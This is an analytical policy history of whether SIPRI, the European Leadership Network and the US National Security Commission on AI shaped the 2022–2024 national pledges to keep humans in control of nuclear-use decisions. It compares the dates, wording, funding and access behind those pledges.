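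By this time the two institutes were drawing on each other's work. Saltini cites SIPRI's 2020 report repeatedly. Chernavskikh cites both her study and the ELN's survey of Russian thinking, his source for Russian military researchers' doubts about current AI. Fei Su, a co-author of SIPRI's 2020 report, spoke on a panel about Saltini's report held by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (listed in the center's *Artificial Intelligence and NC3*). The institutes' agreement on human control should therefore count for little more than one piece of evidence.

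### Was the advice new?

Human control over nuclear use was already an old principle by 2020. Saltini notes that American and Soviet planners learned during the Cold War that automated warning systems raise false alarms, and that both sides concluded they needed people to check the data and make the final decision. From about 2018, researchers added an account of how modern AI might weaken that control.

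RAND, an American research organization that works largely for the US military, published Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018. Jaganath Sankaran, in an essay excerpted in War News Updates' *Should Artificial Intelligence Play An Important Role In Nuclear Weapons Command* (2019), described RAND's finding that experts expected AI to spread in decision aids and perhaps become a "trusted advisor" in nuclear command. This forecast did not call for a pledge, but it identified early the problem that a promise about the final decision leaves open. In December 2019, Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a state is more likely to accept risky automation if it fears losing its ability to retaliate. SIPRI and the European Leadership Network both later cited their paper.

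In September 2019, nine months before SIPRI's recommendations, Breaking Defense (2019) reported on the views of Jack Shanahan, the general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, under the headline "No AI For Nuclear Command & Control". This was one general's opinion, not a government commitment, but it shows that at least part of the Pentagon had reached the position before SIPRI's final report could have suggested it.

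Michael Klare made the argument about the earlier steps two months before SIPRI's report, in *'Skynet' Revisited*, which the Arms Control Association published in April 2020. He warned that humans might keep the final authority to launch while machines did most of the work of assessing the enemy's intentions and narrowing down the possible responses. The word "informing" in the July 2022 formula addresses this concern. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made its own recommendation on human control in March 2021, the same month as the ELN's first workshop report.

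SIPRI may have been among the first to list a public commitment to human control as a measure for every nuclear-armed state, and it did so before the American commission reported. Otherwise, people who worked on the subject generally agreed on human control. The institutes' more unusual ideas were the rule separating warning from launch, the algorithms trained on different data, the legal ban and the moratorium. None of these had appeared in a pledge by the end of 2024.

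### Recommendations and pledges by date

The table pairs each recommendation with the nearest pledge that followed it, up to the end of 2024.

| Date | Recommendation | Nearest later pledge | How close they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Boulanin and colleagues: states commit to human control over the launch decision | United Kingdom, June 2022; Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Same substance, in common words |
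| June 2020 | Boulanin and colleagues: people interpret warning data and stand between warning and launch | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Partial: "informing" could cover warning, but there is no rule on separation |
| June 2020 | Boulanin and colleagues: a possible legal ban on fully automated command and control | None | No match |
| March 2021 | Kubiak and colleagues: a human remains in the decision-making process | United States, October 2022 | Same principle; "in the loop" was already a standard term |
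| June 2021 | Mishra and colleagues: maintain human control in nuclear decisions, with discussion of "all decision-making processes" | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, July 2022 | Similar breadth, different wording |
| November 2023 | Saltini: a moratorium on high-risk models in sensitive parts of NC3 | None | No match |
| November 2023 | Saltini: US–China and US–Russia government talks on human control | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Same subject and channel for China; nothing comparable with Russia |
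| September 2024 | SIPRI: no recommendation on human control | Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Nothing to compare |

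## What access did the institutes have to governments, and who paid for the work?

SIPRI put its arguments to officials mainly through workshops, and the ELN did so through members who had run defence and foreign ministries. The US State Department paid for Saltini's study. In 2023 a House of Lords committee on AI in weapons took evidence from SIPRI's Vincent Boulanin, and the ELN's chair sat on the committee. But most of these contacts came after the 2022 pledges. There is little sign that governments went beyond what they had already promised when people from the institutes asked them to.

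Access means a chance to argue a case to the people who draft or approve a pledge. Research has an effect if it changes what those people write. Access is much easier to document than the effect of research, because institutes name their funders and hold many of their events in public.

### SIPRI's workshops

The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private American foundation, paid for the two-year project behind SIPRI's 2020 report. In their acknowledgements, Boulanin and colleagues thank the experts who came to events in Stockholm, Beijing, Colombo, New York, Geneva and Seoul. Beijing is the only capital of a nuclear-armed state on that list, which leaves out Moscow as well as London, Paris and Washington, where governments wrote the 2022 pledges. Participants can travel, so the cities are weak evidence of who attended. But governments post their disarmament diplomats to New York and Geneva,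 and SIPRI seems to have been better placed to meet those diplomats and Chinese specialists than to meet the defence officials who draft nuclear policy.

Who attended matters more. The acknowledgements describe the participants only as an "international group of experts" and give no names, jobs or nationalities. They may all have been academics and retired officers, or one of them may have gone on to draft the British strategy. A list of participants would help to settle this. If it included someone who later worked on a 2022 text, there would be a documented link between SIPRI and that pledge, dating from at least two years before it.

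At least one serving official seems to have contributed to the project. The 2020 report cites a chapter by A. Kaspersen and C. King in SIPRI's 2019 volume. King appears to be Christopher King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, who later advised the House of Lords committee on nuclear weapons. He worked for the United Nations, not for a government that could make a pledge.

SIPRI also had well-connected people on its governing board. Jan Eliasson, a former Swedish foreign minister, chaired it in 2020, and the other members included a Russian, a Frenchman, an Indian and an American, but nobody from China. Such a board can help an institute reach governments, but SIPRI states that its board is not responsible for what its researchers publish, and there is no evidence that any member took the 2020 report to a ministry.

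### Funders in common

Carnegie, which funded SIPRI's 2020 recommendations, had no nuclear policy of its own to defend, so there is little reason to worry that it chose researchers who already agreed with it, as a ministry might. The recommendations are therefore slightly better evidence of independent thinking than a study that a nuclear-armed state paid for.

The Carnegie Corporation has also funded the ELN. Its list of grants, *European Leadership Network*, shows about $3.7 million for the network between 2015 and 2023 under its peace and security programme. The largest grant, $1,172,000, came in 2023. The list does not link any of this money to work on AI.

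By 2025 the institutes also shared a government funder, the German Federal Foreign Office. Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) thank the ministry for funding their SIPRI paper, *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*. Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues (2025) also thank it in their ELN policy brief, *Technological complexity and risk reduction*. Both papers appeared after Biden and Xi met, so neither could have influenced the pledges made up to then.

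Germany has no nuclear weapons and so cannot make such a pledge, but it can fund research on the states that can. Pogrebna and colleagues address their first recommendation to the Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons that includes Germany, so the funder was also part of the intended audience. This gave the ELN easy access to a sympathetic government, but not to one that decides how nuclear weapons are used.

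### The State Department's grant

The US State Department's Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance sponsored Saltini's study. The United States had promised human control over nuclear use more than fifteen months before the study came out.

The bureau may have wanted support for a position it already held. A European network urging all five nuclear powers to keep a human in the loop would sound less self-interested than an American diplomat doing the same. Or the bureau may have wanted information. Saltini's project surveyed expert thinking in China and Russia, which would be useful to diplomats hoping for a matching statement from either country.

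A change in American diplomacy that year fits the second explanation slightly better. In February 2023 the State Department published a draft declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which included a promise of human control over nuclear use. Su and colleagues report that the declaration no longer included the promise when it was launched internationally in November, because consultations with allies suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". The department therefore had a reason to pay for some of that discussion. The change does not show why the bureau approved the grant, but the bureau's call for proposals or the ELN's application might.

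The grant is good evidence of access, because a sponsor normally hears about a project's findings and the bureau's job was arms control. If the study had any effect in Washington, it was probably on how American officials approached Beijing, since the United States had already settled its own policy. A briefing paper for the talks with China that drew on Saltini's survey would show this, but none is public.

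Saltini proposed a moratorium that went well beyond American policy. This counts against the idea that the bureau simply bought an endorsement when it paid for the research. It also provides a rough test of influence, because adoption is most telling when a recommendation differs from the sponsor's position. The United States kept the part of the research it already agreed with but had not adopted the moratorium by the end of 2024.

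American funding may also have made the study less persuasive abroad. It carried the State Department's name and noted that China had not been clear about AI in its nuclear forces, so a Chinese official could reasonably have taken it as an American request. SIPRI's 2020 report, which had a private funder and drew on a workshop in Beijing, was probably easier for Chinese readers to accept.

### Former ministers and officers

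The ELN's contacts came mainly from its membership, which Pogrebna and colleagues put at more than 450 past, present and future European leaders. Des Browne, the former British defence secretary, has chaired the network since it began, according to *Des Browne*, a biography on its website. The Charity Commission's official register, *Trustees European Leadership Network*, also lists David Triesman, a former Foreign Office minister, and Malcolm Rifkind, who was defence secretary and then foreign secretary in the 1990s.

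People with such careers can usually get a meeting at their old department. But a Conservative government published the British pledge in June 2022, when Browne and Triesman were opposition Labour members of the House of Lords. Rifkind is a Conservative, but nothing on record connects him or the other two to the drafting.

Graham Stacey helped to write both of the ELN's 2021 workshop reports, which came out before the pledges. He had spent nearly forty years in defence and had been chief of staff of NATO Transformation, the part of the alliance that plans its future forces. As a retired air marshal, he would have been credible to serving officers. But NATO itself made none of the main pledges, and officers who had worked with Stacey may already have shared his views on human control.

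In at least one case, the ELN's direct access to ministers seems not to have changed policy. The Biden administration had ordered a "failsafe" review, an independent check on the safety and reliability of nuclear weapons, command systems and warning systems. In March 2023 Browne asked British ministers in the House of Lords whether they would carry out a similar one, and a defence minister had to answer him in public (Hansard's *Nuclear Weapons* (2023), from the official record of Parliament). Two years later, Pogrebna and colleagues wrote that the other four NPT nuclear powers had "yet to follow suit". Britain might have done a review in secret, but if so the ELN does not seem to have known.

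It is also hard to say whom Browne was speaking for. Since 2014 he had been vice-chairman of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers. If the government had agreed to a review, the credit might have belonged to that organization, to the ELN, or to Browne himself, a former defence secretary with his own views. The same uncertainty would apply to anything he said to officials about AI.

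### The Vienna panel

On 21 March 2024 the ELN and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP) held a public discussion of Saltini's report, in person and online. Fei Su of SIPRI joined Saltini on the panel, with Héloïse Fayet of the French Institute of International Relations and Oleg Shakirov, a Russian specialist at Johns Hopkins University. All four were researchers. Diplomats may have been in the audience, since many countries keep missions in Vienna, but VCDNP does not say in its account who attended.

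Su's work came eight months before the Biden–Xi affirmation, so it could have influenced it. Su noted the same gap in China's official position as Saltini's study did. She also reported a consensus among Chinese experts that people should make the final decision, which suggested that the gap would be easy to fill. American officials could have found this useful, but they could also have read it in Saltini's report or learned it from their embassy in Beijing.

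The panel agreed that all five states regarded full automation of nuclear command as inconceivable. If so, the governments did not need the panel to convince them. The speakers were more concerned with questions that the pledges leave open. Su wanted benchmarks for how much AI in nuclear command is acceptable. The panel had noted that states interpret "human in the loop" differently, and Shakirov suggested that the five powers write a shared glossary to help prevent misunderstandings.

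The most direct evidence on access comes from Fayet, who described a divide between France's experts and its government on AI and nuclear weapons and called for a stronger expert community. French think tanks agreed that France should keep AI out of its nuclear command, while officials considered the technology too new to judge. France had nevertheless joined the three-power pledge almost two years earlier. If French experts were that far from their own government in 2024, a think tank in Stockholm or London is unlikely to have persuaded it in 2022. The institutes could still have influenced France indirectly if French officials picked up the idea from their British and American colleagues, who may have had closer contact with researchers.

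### What the institutes claim for themselves

On a page about its advisory board, titled *Des Browne*, the European Leadership Network (ELN) writes that the board's members offer "unique access to the decision-makers and other groups" that it hopes to reach. This claim is plausible given who the members are, but the ELN does not say there that any decision-maker changed course.

In *The ELN at 10*, Browne and Shetty (2021) recall that the network's founders set it up to advance multilateral nuclear disarmament by bringing together former and current leaders from wider Europe. In their 2025 brief, Pogrebna and colleagues describe plans for "a sustained campaign to implement the recommendations" of the ELN's project on new technologies. The campaign would target states with and without nuclear weapons and work through the NPT's review meetings and NATO, among other channels. Because these plans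 date from 2025, they are not evidence of what the ELN achieved in 2022.

SIPRI describes its role more modestly, as providing "data, analysis and recommendations, based on open sources" to policymakers and others. Su and colleagues review the pledges up to November 2024 and credit them to the governments that made them, without mentioning any role for their own institute. They cite SIPRI's 2020 report and Saltini's study only as sources on what AI could do in nuclear forces. This omission is weak evidence against influence, since institutes have good reason to mention their successes. But researchers seldom boast in policy papers, and they may not know which officials read their work.

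### The House of Lords committee

The House of Lords, the unelected chamber of the British Parliament, set up a committee in 2023 to examine AI in weapon systems. The inquiry came too late to influence the British pledge of June 2022, but it could still have led the government to extend that pledge or press other states harder to copy it. Both institutes had a connection to the committee. Browne and Triesman sat on it, and Boulanin gave evidence. The European Leadership Network's *David Triesman* describes Triesman as a founding member of the network.

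Boulanin appeared on 30 March 2023 with Yasmin Afina of Chatham House, a London think tank, and Charles Ovink of the UN's disarmament office. Boulanin had led SIPRI's work on AI and nuclear risk, but according to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he spoke mainly about autonomous weapons and the wider competition in military AI, and did not mention nuclear weapons. He suggested ways to keep autonomous weapons under human control on the battlefield, where commanders could limit a drone to ten minutes over a target area or put up fences to keep civilians out. Ovink and Afina both mentioned nuclear decisions, which gave him a chance to raise SIPRI's recommendations. When a member asked each witness for one recommendation to the government, Boulanin urged it to keep clarifying how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons. Browne, who also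 attended, asked Boulanin about legal reviews of new weapons.

The committee turned to nuclear weapons on 15 June. Its witnesses were James Johnson, a University of Aberdeen lecturer who had written a book on AI and nuclear strategy, and Christopher King. Neither institute had a witness, though King was probably the Christopher King who contributed to SIPRI's 2019 volume. His one recommendation was that Britain work with the other nuclear powers to reduce risk, including through "the maintenance of human control over the launch of nuclear weapons". He thought the 2026 NPT review conference might record such a commitment. SIPRI had given similar advice, but the British government had already made the commitment for itself, and King's job gave him plenty of other reasons to suggest it.

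King also told the committee, in its *Corrected oral evidence* for 15 June 2023, that the subject had come up in talks on reducing nuclear risk at track 1 (officials only), track 1.5 (officials and outside experts) and track 2 (outside experts only). Officials could therefore have heard about human control from many people by mid-2023, including other officials. Proof that one of them had attended a SIPRI or ELN event would add little to the case that either institute influenced a state's pledge.

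The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023. The UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* explains that the members feared an attacker could hack an AI tool or corrupt its training data, and that people might treat its statistical guesses as facts. They asked the government to lead international efforts towards "a prohibition on the use of AI in nuclear command, control and communications". Neither of the June witnesses had proposed anything so broad. Johnson had suggested banning AI that launches nuclear weapons by itself, which would not cover warning and planning software.

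Saltini's study had come out eighteen days earlier, and two members of the committee had close ties to her employer. The timing and the ties are weak evidence of influence, because the proposals differ. She wanted to halt high-risk models in the most sensitive functions until they became safe enough, while the committee wanted to prohibit AI throughout nuclear command. The committee had also probably agreed most of its text before her study appeared. Browne and Triesman could have raised the ELN's ideas in private, but neither asked a question at the session on nuclear weapons.

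In February 2024, the Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) repeated the government's promise to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". It also said the government was encouraging other nuclear states to make a similar commitment, but it did not agree to seek a prohibition. Although Johnson had referred in June to Britain's "AI-free nuclear pledge", the wording of the promise allows for AI in the systems around the decision to use nuclear weapons.

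When the Lords debated the report in April 2024, Lord Lisvane, who chaired the committee, complained that the government accepted human control but did not "commit to removing AI entirely" (Hansard (2024)). The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, responded by calling on all other nuclear states to match the British commitment (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024)). Browne also spoke, pressing the government to define autonomous weapons, but did not mention nuclear command.

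The inquiry gave ministers two occasions to repeat the pledge and ask other states to follow it. That may have helped keep attention on the subject in the months before Biden and Xi met. But the ministry said it was already encouraging other states to do so, and its position on AI in nuclear command was the same after the inquiry as before.

The reply is more useful as evidence of the advice behind the original pledge. In 2021 the Ministry of Defence set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, chaired by a senior civil servant, with members from the armed forces, universities, industry and civil society. The ministry says the panel "advised on the development of the Defence AI Strategy", the document that contains the June 2022 pledge. It does not say whether the panel discussed nuclear weapons. But the panel had a documented role in the strategy before publication, and neither SIPRI nor the ELN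 is known to have had one. The panel's membership list and the minutes of its first six meetings, which the ministry published in 2024, are therefore a better place to look for outside influence on the British text than workshop guest lists.

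## Where did the 2022 commitments come from?

The most likely outside source for the 2022 pledges is the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI). In March 2021 it advised the Pentagon to promise, in its next Nuclear Posture Review, that only humans would authorize nuclear use. The review included a promise of that kind. By then France, the United Kingdom and the United States had made a similar promise in nearly the same words and described it as long-standing policy. None of the three passages on human control names a source, so the case for any outside influence depends on dates, wording and circumstances.

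### The five-power statement of January 2022

The leaders of the five NPT nuclear powers issued the first joint nuclear text of 2022 on 3 January, the date on the UK Government's *Joint Statement on preventing nuclear war and avoiding arms races* (2022). In the text, which appears in China Daily's *Joint statement of the leaders of the five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), they affirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but did not mention AI, automation or human control over launch decisions. The tenet closest to human control is their promise to strengthen national measures against unauthorized or unintended use. A state could keep that promise by fitting better locks to its warheads, without changing who interprets its warning data.

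The US government treated the two commitments as separate. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) includes the January statement on its second page and the promise of a human in the loop eleven pages later, but does not link them. China and Russia signed the January statement, which did not commit them to human control over nuclear use.

Think tanks had asked for the January statement as well. In early 2020, BASIC, a British think tank that works on nuclear disarmament, urged the five powers to issue a statement in the spirit of the sentence about nuclear war. Later that year, the experts in a dialogue run by CSIS, the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, recommended restating the sentence. The five powers did so almost word for word. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had written the sentence in 1985, and BASIC reported that China had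 already tried to get the other four to repeat it. The match between the recommendations and the statement is therefore weak evidence that the think tanks influenced it.

### The three texts compared

The British government published its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy on 15 June. In a passage on AI and deterrence near the end, the government warns of "machine-speed escalation" but also suggests that better modelling could help leaders avoid miscalculation. It then promises to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control and encourages other nuclear states to do the same.

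France, the United Kingdom and the United States dated their working paper 29 July, three days before the NPT review conference opened. Human control is the seventh of nine measures they suggested the conference could endorse. According to the 2022 statement from CSIS's dialogue, the conference ended in late August without a final document because Russia objected to language about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. The list therefore remained a statement by three governments.

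In October the Pentagon put its promise of human control at the end of a paragraph about accidental launches. Earlier in the paragraph, it said that American land-based missiles are not on "hair trigger" alert and that several layers of control prevent a "misinformed, accidental, or unauthorized launch". It also said that the United States can launch while under attack but does not rely on doing so.

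| | United Kingdom, June | Three powers, July | United States, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "human political control" | "human control and involvement" | a human "in the loop" |
| Scope | nuclear weapons, "at all times" | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | the same actions |
| Decisions | no further detail | "sovereign decisions" on nuclear employment | the president's decisions to "initiate and terminate" nuclear employment |
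| Mentions AI? | Yes | No | No |
| Link to earlier policy | control "is maintained" | "Consistent with long-standing policy" | "will maintain" |
| Asks other states to follow? | Yes, directly | Indirectly, by offering the measure to the conference | No |

Only the British government mentioned AI. The Arms Control Association lists all three texts in a factsheet about AI, which is reasonable because "in the loop" is a term from automation. But the lack of any mention of AI in the other two is weak evidence that AI research did not prompt them. Officials who had just read a SIPRI report on machine learning would probably have named the technology, but they had no need to if they were only adding one more safeguard to a list about accidents. The drafters may also have left AI out on purpose so that the promise would cover any kind of automation.

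The American and three-power texts go further than the British one because they cover the information that leaders receive. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article of June 2025, shows why this matters with an example from November 1979, when someone mistakenly loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer. The tape held the data that a real attack would produce. According to the article, an AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to detect the mistake.

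If a president acted on such a report, there would still be human political control, so the British promise would be kept. According to the article, it is unclear whether governments include early warning in "the loop", but critics can at least cite the word "informing" in the other two texts to argue that they should.

### Shared phrases

The working paper and the posture review have several other passages in common. In both, the governments accept a "special charge to be responsible custodians" of nuclear weapons and promise procedures that allow "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This time is for "leaders" in the working paper and for "the President" in the posture review. The human-control clause likewise refers to "sovereign decisions" in the working paper and "decisions by the President" in the posture review.

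These differences suggest that someone adapted an American text for three countries. Both texts also refer to the use of nuclear weapons as "employment", a standard word in American military writing. Although the review came out three months after the paper, the Pentagon had sent Congress a classified version in March 2022, so the review's language may have existed before the three governments finished their paper. They may also have negotiated the clause together, with the Pentagon then reusing it.

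Other parts of the working paper seem to come from Britain. In June the British government described its work to "reduce the risk of nuclear conflict and enhance mutual trust and security". The July paper contains the same words, along with most of a British sentence about dialogue between states with and without nuclear weapons. It does not contain the phrase "human political control", which is another reason to think that the human-control clause came from Washington.

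These overlaps are a useful standard for judging whether the governments also borrowed from the institutes. When the governments reused one another's language, they repeated long and fairly unusual strings of words. The longest match with SIPRI's recommendation is "maintain human control", three common words that any official could have written without reading SIPRI's work.

The phrase "Consistent with long-standing policy" is also evidence against research influence, because an old policy would not have needed a study of AI to create it. Governments have a reason to describe a new promise this way, since announcing a change might suggest that they had once considered letting machines decide. But the word "maintain" also appears in all three pledges, and SIPRI itself concluded in 2020 that the nuclear-armed states already accepted the principle. The governments' description is probably accurate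 for the final decision. It is harder to check for the steps that inform the decision, because governments had said little about those steps in public before 2022.

### The American commission's recommendation

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Its final report included a chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons because they thought nobody could verify it. They proposed five other ways to reduce the risks, the first of which was human control over nuclear use.

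They wanted the United States to state clearly and publicly, in its next Nuclear Posture Review, that only humans, "not... an AI-enabled or autonomous system", may authorize nuclear use. It would then press Russia, China and the other nuclear-armed states to issue similar statements. If Russia and China refused, they proposed an international pressure campaign against the two countries.

The commissioners argued that a statement would make existing policy more visible and show that the United States meant to use AI responsibly. It might also reduce other countries' fear of a surprise attack launched by American software. Nobody could verify such promises, but the commissioners thought they could still help with what they called a prisoner's dilemma. A state that would rather keep humans in charge may automate its launch system if it suspects a rival is doing so. If each state has some confidence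 in the others' restraint, it has less reason to automate.

The commissioners were unsure whether Moscow and Beijing shared their concern. They cited public reports that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorization. Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to say that their government would make an equivalent commitment. The commissioners therefore also recommended discussing AI in the existing strategic talks with Russia and creating a similar dialogue with China. In a note, they accepted that promises might not restrain a government whose leaders trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

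The NSCAI recommendation matches events more closely than anything the two institutes published before the pledges. NSCAI was an official adviser to the US government, which later acted. It named the document in which the promise should appear, and a promise appeared there nineteen months later. The recommendation also came before all the American pledges in the Arms Control Association's factsheet, the first of which is the three-power paper. The British appeal to other nuclear states resembles the second half of the recommendation too, though the commission had addressed it to Washington.

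The Pentagon's promise differs in two ways from what the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence asked for. The commission wanted the Pentagon to name AI, but the Pentagon did not. The promise also goes further than the commission's request, which was for human control only over the authorization to use nuclear weapons. In a note, the commission said that AI "should assist" with early warning, launch detection and combining data from several sensors. The Pentagon's promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions.

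The Pentagon may have supplied the extra words itself. Elsewhere in the review, the US Department of Defense lists five functions of nuclear command and control:

- detecting an attack, warning of it and working out what kind of attack it is;
- planning;
- holding conferences at which leaders make decisions;
- "receiving and executing Presidential orders";
- managing and directing the forces.

The first three items on this list inform a decision and the fourth carries it out, so an officer who knew the list could have arrived at "informing and executing" without reading anything about AI.

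The promise's appearance in the posture review is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the review is the natural place for such a promise. We can estimate how much weaker with the odds form of Bayes' rule. Suppose the starting odds that NSCAI influenced the promise are 1:4. If NSCAI did influence it, the promise would probably appear in the review, say with probability 0.8. If the administration made the promise for other reasons, it could have used a speech or a diplomatic paper, but it might still have chosen the review, say with probability 0.4.

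1/4 × 0.8/0.4 = 0.5, or 1:2

On these illustrative figures, the chance of influence rises from 20% to about 33%. NSCAI has a stronger claim than either institute to have influenced the commitments, but the published texts do not prove that it did. The Pentagon never names the commission in the review, although in the same part it names the defence authorization act that required the failsafe review. The law required the Pentagon to carry out the failsafe review but not to follow NSCAI, so the commission's absence from the text is only weak evidence against its influence.

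### What the commission's notes cite

SIPRI might still have influenced the promise indirectly, by persuading NSCAI. SIPRI's report came out nine months before NSCAI's, and both recommended a public commitment to human control. But none of the 32 endnotes to the weapons chapter of NSCAI's report cites SIPRI or the ELN.

The commissioners cite the Pentagon's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* for the existing American policy and a magazine article for the Russian system. They also cite outside researchers, including a January 2021 paper on AI and international stability by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank. Horowitz and Scharre had also written, with a third researcher, the 2019 study on nuclear stability that SIPRI and the ELN both cited. The commission and the two institutes probably all drew on American specialists like these,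 which would make similar recommendations likely even if none of the three had read the others' work.

Endnotes are an imperfect record of influence, because writers use them more often to support facts than to credit ideas. The commissioners also say they consulted civil society, academic organizations and government agencies, which the chapter does not name. The probability that they would leave SIPRI's report out of the notes is perhaps 0.5 if they took the idea from SIPRI, and perhaps 0.95 if they did not. With the same starting odds of 1:4, the missing citation lowers the odds that SIPRI influenced the commission to about 1:8.

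The evidence that the ELN influenced NSCAI is even weaker. The ELN's first workshop report on the subject appeared in March 2021, the same month as the commission's final report. The Arms Control Association dates the commission's recommendation to January 2021, and the endnotes show that commission staff were consulting web pages for the chapter that month. The ELN held its pilot workshop on 15 January, so someone could have told a commissioner about it in time, but there is no sign that anyone did.

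### Older rules on authorizing a launch

NSCAI asked the government to "affirm existing U.S. policy" rather than adopt a new principle. It quoted the handbook's rule that using nuclear weapons "requires the explicit authorization of the President", which means software cannot authorize their use.

The rule is physically embodied in the "football", a case of secure communications equipment and nuclear weapons information that accompanies the president. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), a law article, dates it to the 1960s. American weapons also carry permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone without authorization from arming the weapons. NSCAI writes in a note that the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union in the 1970s, and that there may be no equivalent for AI.

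The people who designed these safeguards were worried about accidents, theft, or an officer acting without orders, not machine learning. But a launch by software would also be unauthorized, so the rule needs little change to cover AI. The three governments extended it to AI in their working paper. In the sixth measure on their list, just before the one on human control, they promise to keep nuclear weapons under "persistent positive control", an older term for measures that, in their words, prevent "accidents, incidents and unauthorized detonations".

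Older rules on who may authorize a launch explain the pledge of human control over the final decision well. They explain the part about informing decisions less well, because they do not cover tasks such as reading radar data.

The other American precedent is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. It covers autonomous weapons in general and requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. The directive made Pentagon officials familiar with the question of how to divide tasks between humans and machines.

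But the directive is an unlikely source for the 2022 wording because its standard is looser. It lets the armed forces use an autonomous weapon if the right people have approved it. NSCAI supported this approach, arguing that once a person has authorized an attack, the later steps can run automatically without loss of accountability. In the nuclear pledges, governments promised to involve humans in executing a decision as well as in making it. If they had copied their policy on conventional weapons, they would probably have written "appropriate levels of human judgment".

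### The three-power dialogue

Since 2009, CSIS has run a regular dialogue on nuclear policy for officials and experts from the three countries, with the Royal United Services Institute in London and the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique in Paris. Most members are former senior officials. Serving senior officials from all three governments have also routinely taken part, though they do not sign the group's annual statement. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads, pays for the dialogue's reports.

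The experts were regularly meeting the people who would have to approve a three-power text, or their close colleagues. Neither SIPRI nor the ELN is known to have had such good access before the pledges.

The form of the working paper also fits the dialogue's earlier statements. In 2019 its members wanted the three governments to say more about what CSIS calls their "responsible possession" of nuclear weapons. In 2020 they called for "renewed and public" leadership by the three on nuclear responsibility, transparency and risk reduction before the postponed NPT conference. The governments did this in July 2022 with a joint public paper for that conference, titled "Principles and responsible practices", which had sections on disarmament and risk reduction.

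The human-control promise does not come from these statements. The members did not mention AI or human control in 2020. In their 2021 statement, which CSIS published after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they came no closer than mentioning the need to address "advanced technologies that shorten warning and decisionmaking timelines". If the dialogue had an effect, it was probably on the decision to publish a joint paper about responsibility. But the serving officials could have brought that idea to the dialogue, in which case the experts were repeating government thinking.

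Two people connected to the ELN, senior network member Tom McKane and senior associate fellow Heather Williams, took part in this group, which included officials from all three governments. Both endorsed the dialogue's 2019 statement, three years before the working paper, and the ELN republished it with a friendly note from the dialogue's co-chairs. But they signed in a personal capacity, and the ELN had not yet begun its project on new technologies. The only text known to have passed between the two bodies went from the dialogue to the ELN.

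War and politics also help explain why the three governments published when they did. The pandemic had delayed the NPT conference from 2020 to August 2022, by which time Russia had invaded Ukraine and made nuclear threats. In the working paper, the three governments condemn Russia's "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric" and then list their own responsible practices. They had a strong reason to draw that contrast in front of the treaty's other members, and promising to keep humans in control helped them do so without giving up much.

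The American review shares this theme. A National Institute for Public Policy commentary (2023) on the review observes that the Pentagon focuses heavily on how the United States acts "responsibly" in contrast to others. The commentary connects this to President Biden's line about leading by "the power of its example", which he had used more than 40 times in two years. AI research could have suggested one item for a list of responsible practices, but it isn't needed to explain why the governments wanted one.

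### How the institutes compare

SIPRI's 2020 report came out early enough to have influenced all three texts. But the governments did not use its distinctive language, and NSCAI and the older rules on authorization are enough to explain the promise about the final decision.

SIPRI's best claim to influence rests on the word "informing" in the pledge. SIPRI had recommended that people be the final interpreters of warning data, whereas NSCAI recommended human control only over authorization, so the pledge is closer to SIPRI's advice on this point. The evidence is thin, though, because American officers had relied on people to check warnings since the Cold War, and the wording could also have come from the Pentagon's own list of command functions.

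The ELN's main study appeared almost 16 months after the working paper, too late to have influenced it. The ELN's June 2021 workshop report was early enough to have done so. Mishra and colleagues write that one aim of the workshop was a better understanding of new technologies "by governmental and military participants", so some officials probably attended. But the German Federal Foreign Office partnered with the ELN on the workshop and paid for it, and Germany was not a party to any of the 2022 texts.

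Emerging technology was also already on the British and American governments' agenda. On the report's web page, dated 17 June 2021, Mishra and colleagues note that Boris Johnson and Joe Biden had signed a New Atlantic Charter the week before, pledging to "embrace the promise and manage the peril of emerging technologies". The charter does not pledge human control over nuclear use, but it shows that the two governments did not need the ELN to interest them in the risks of new technology.

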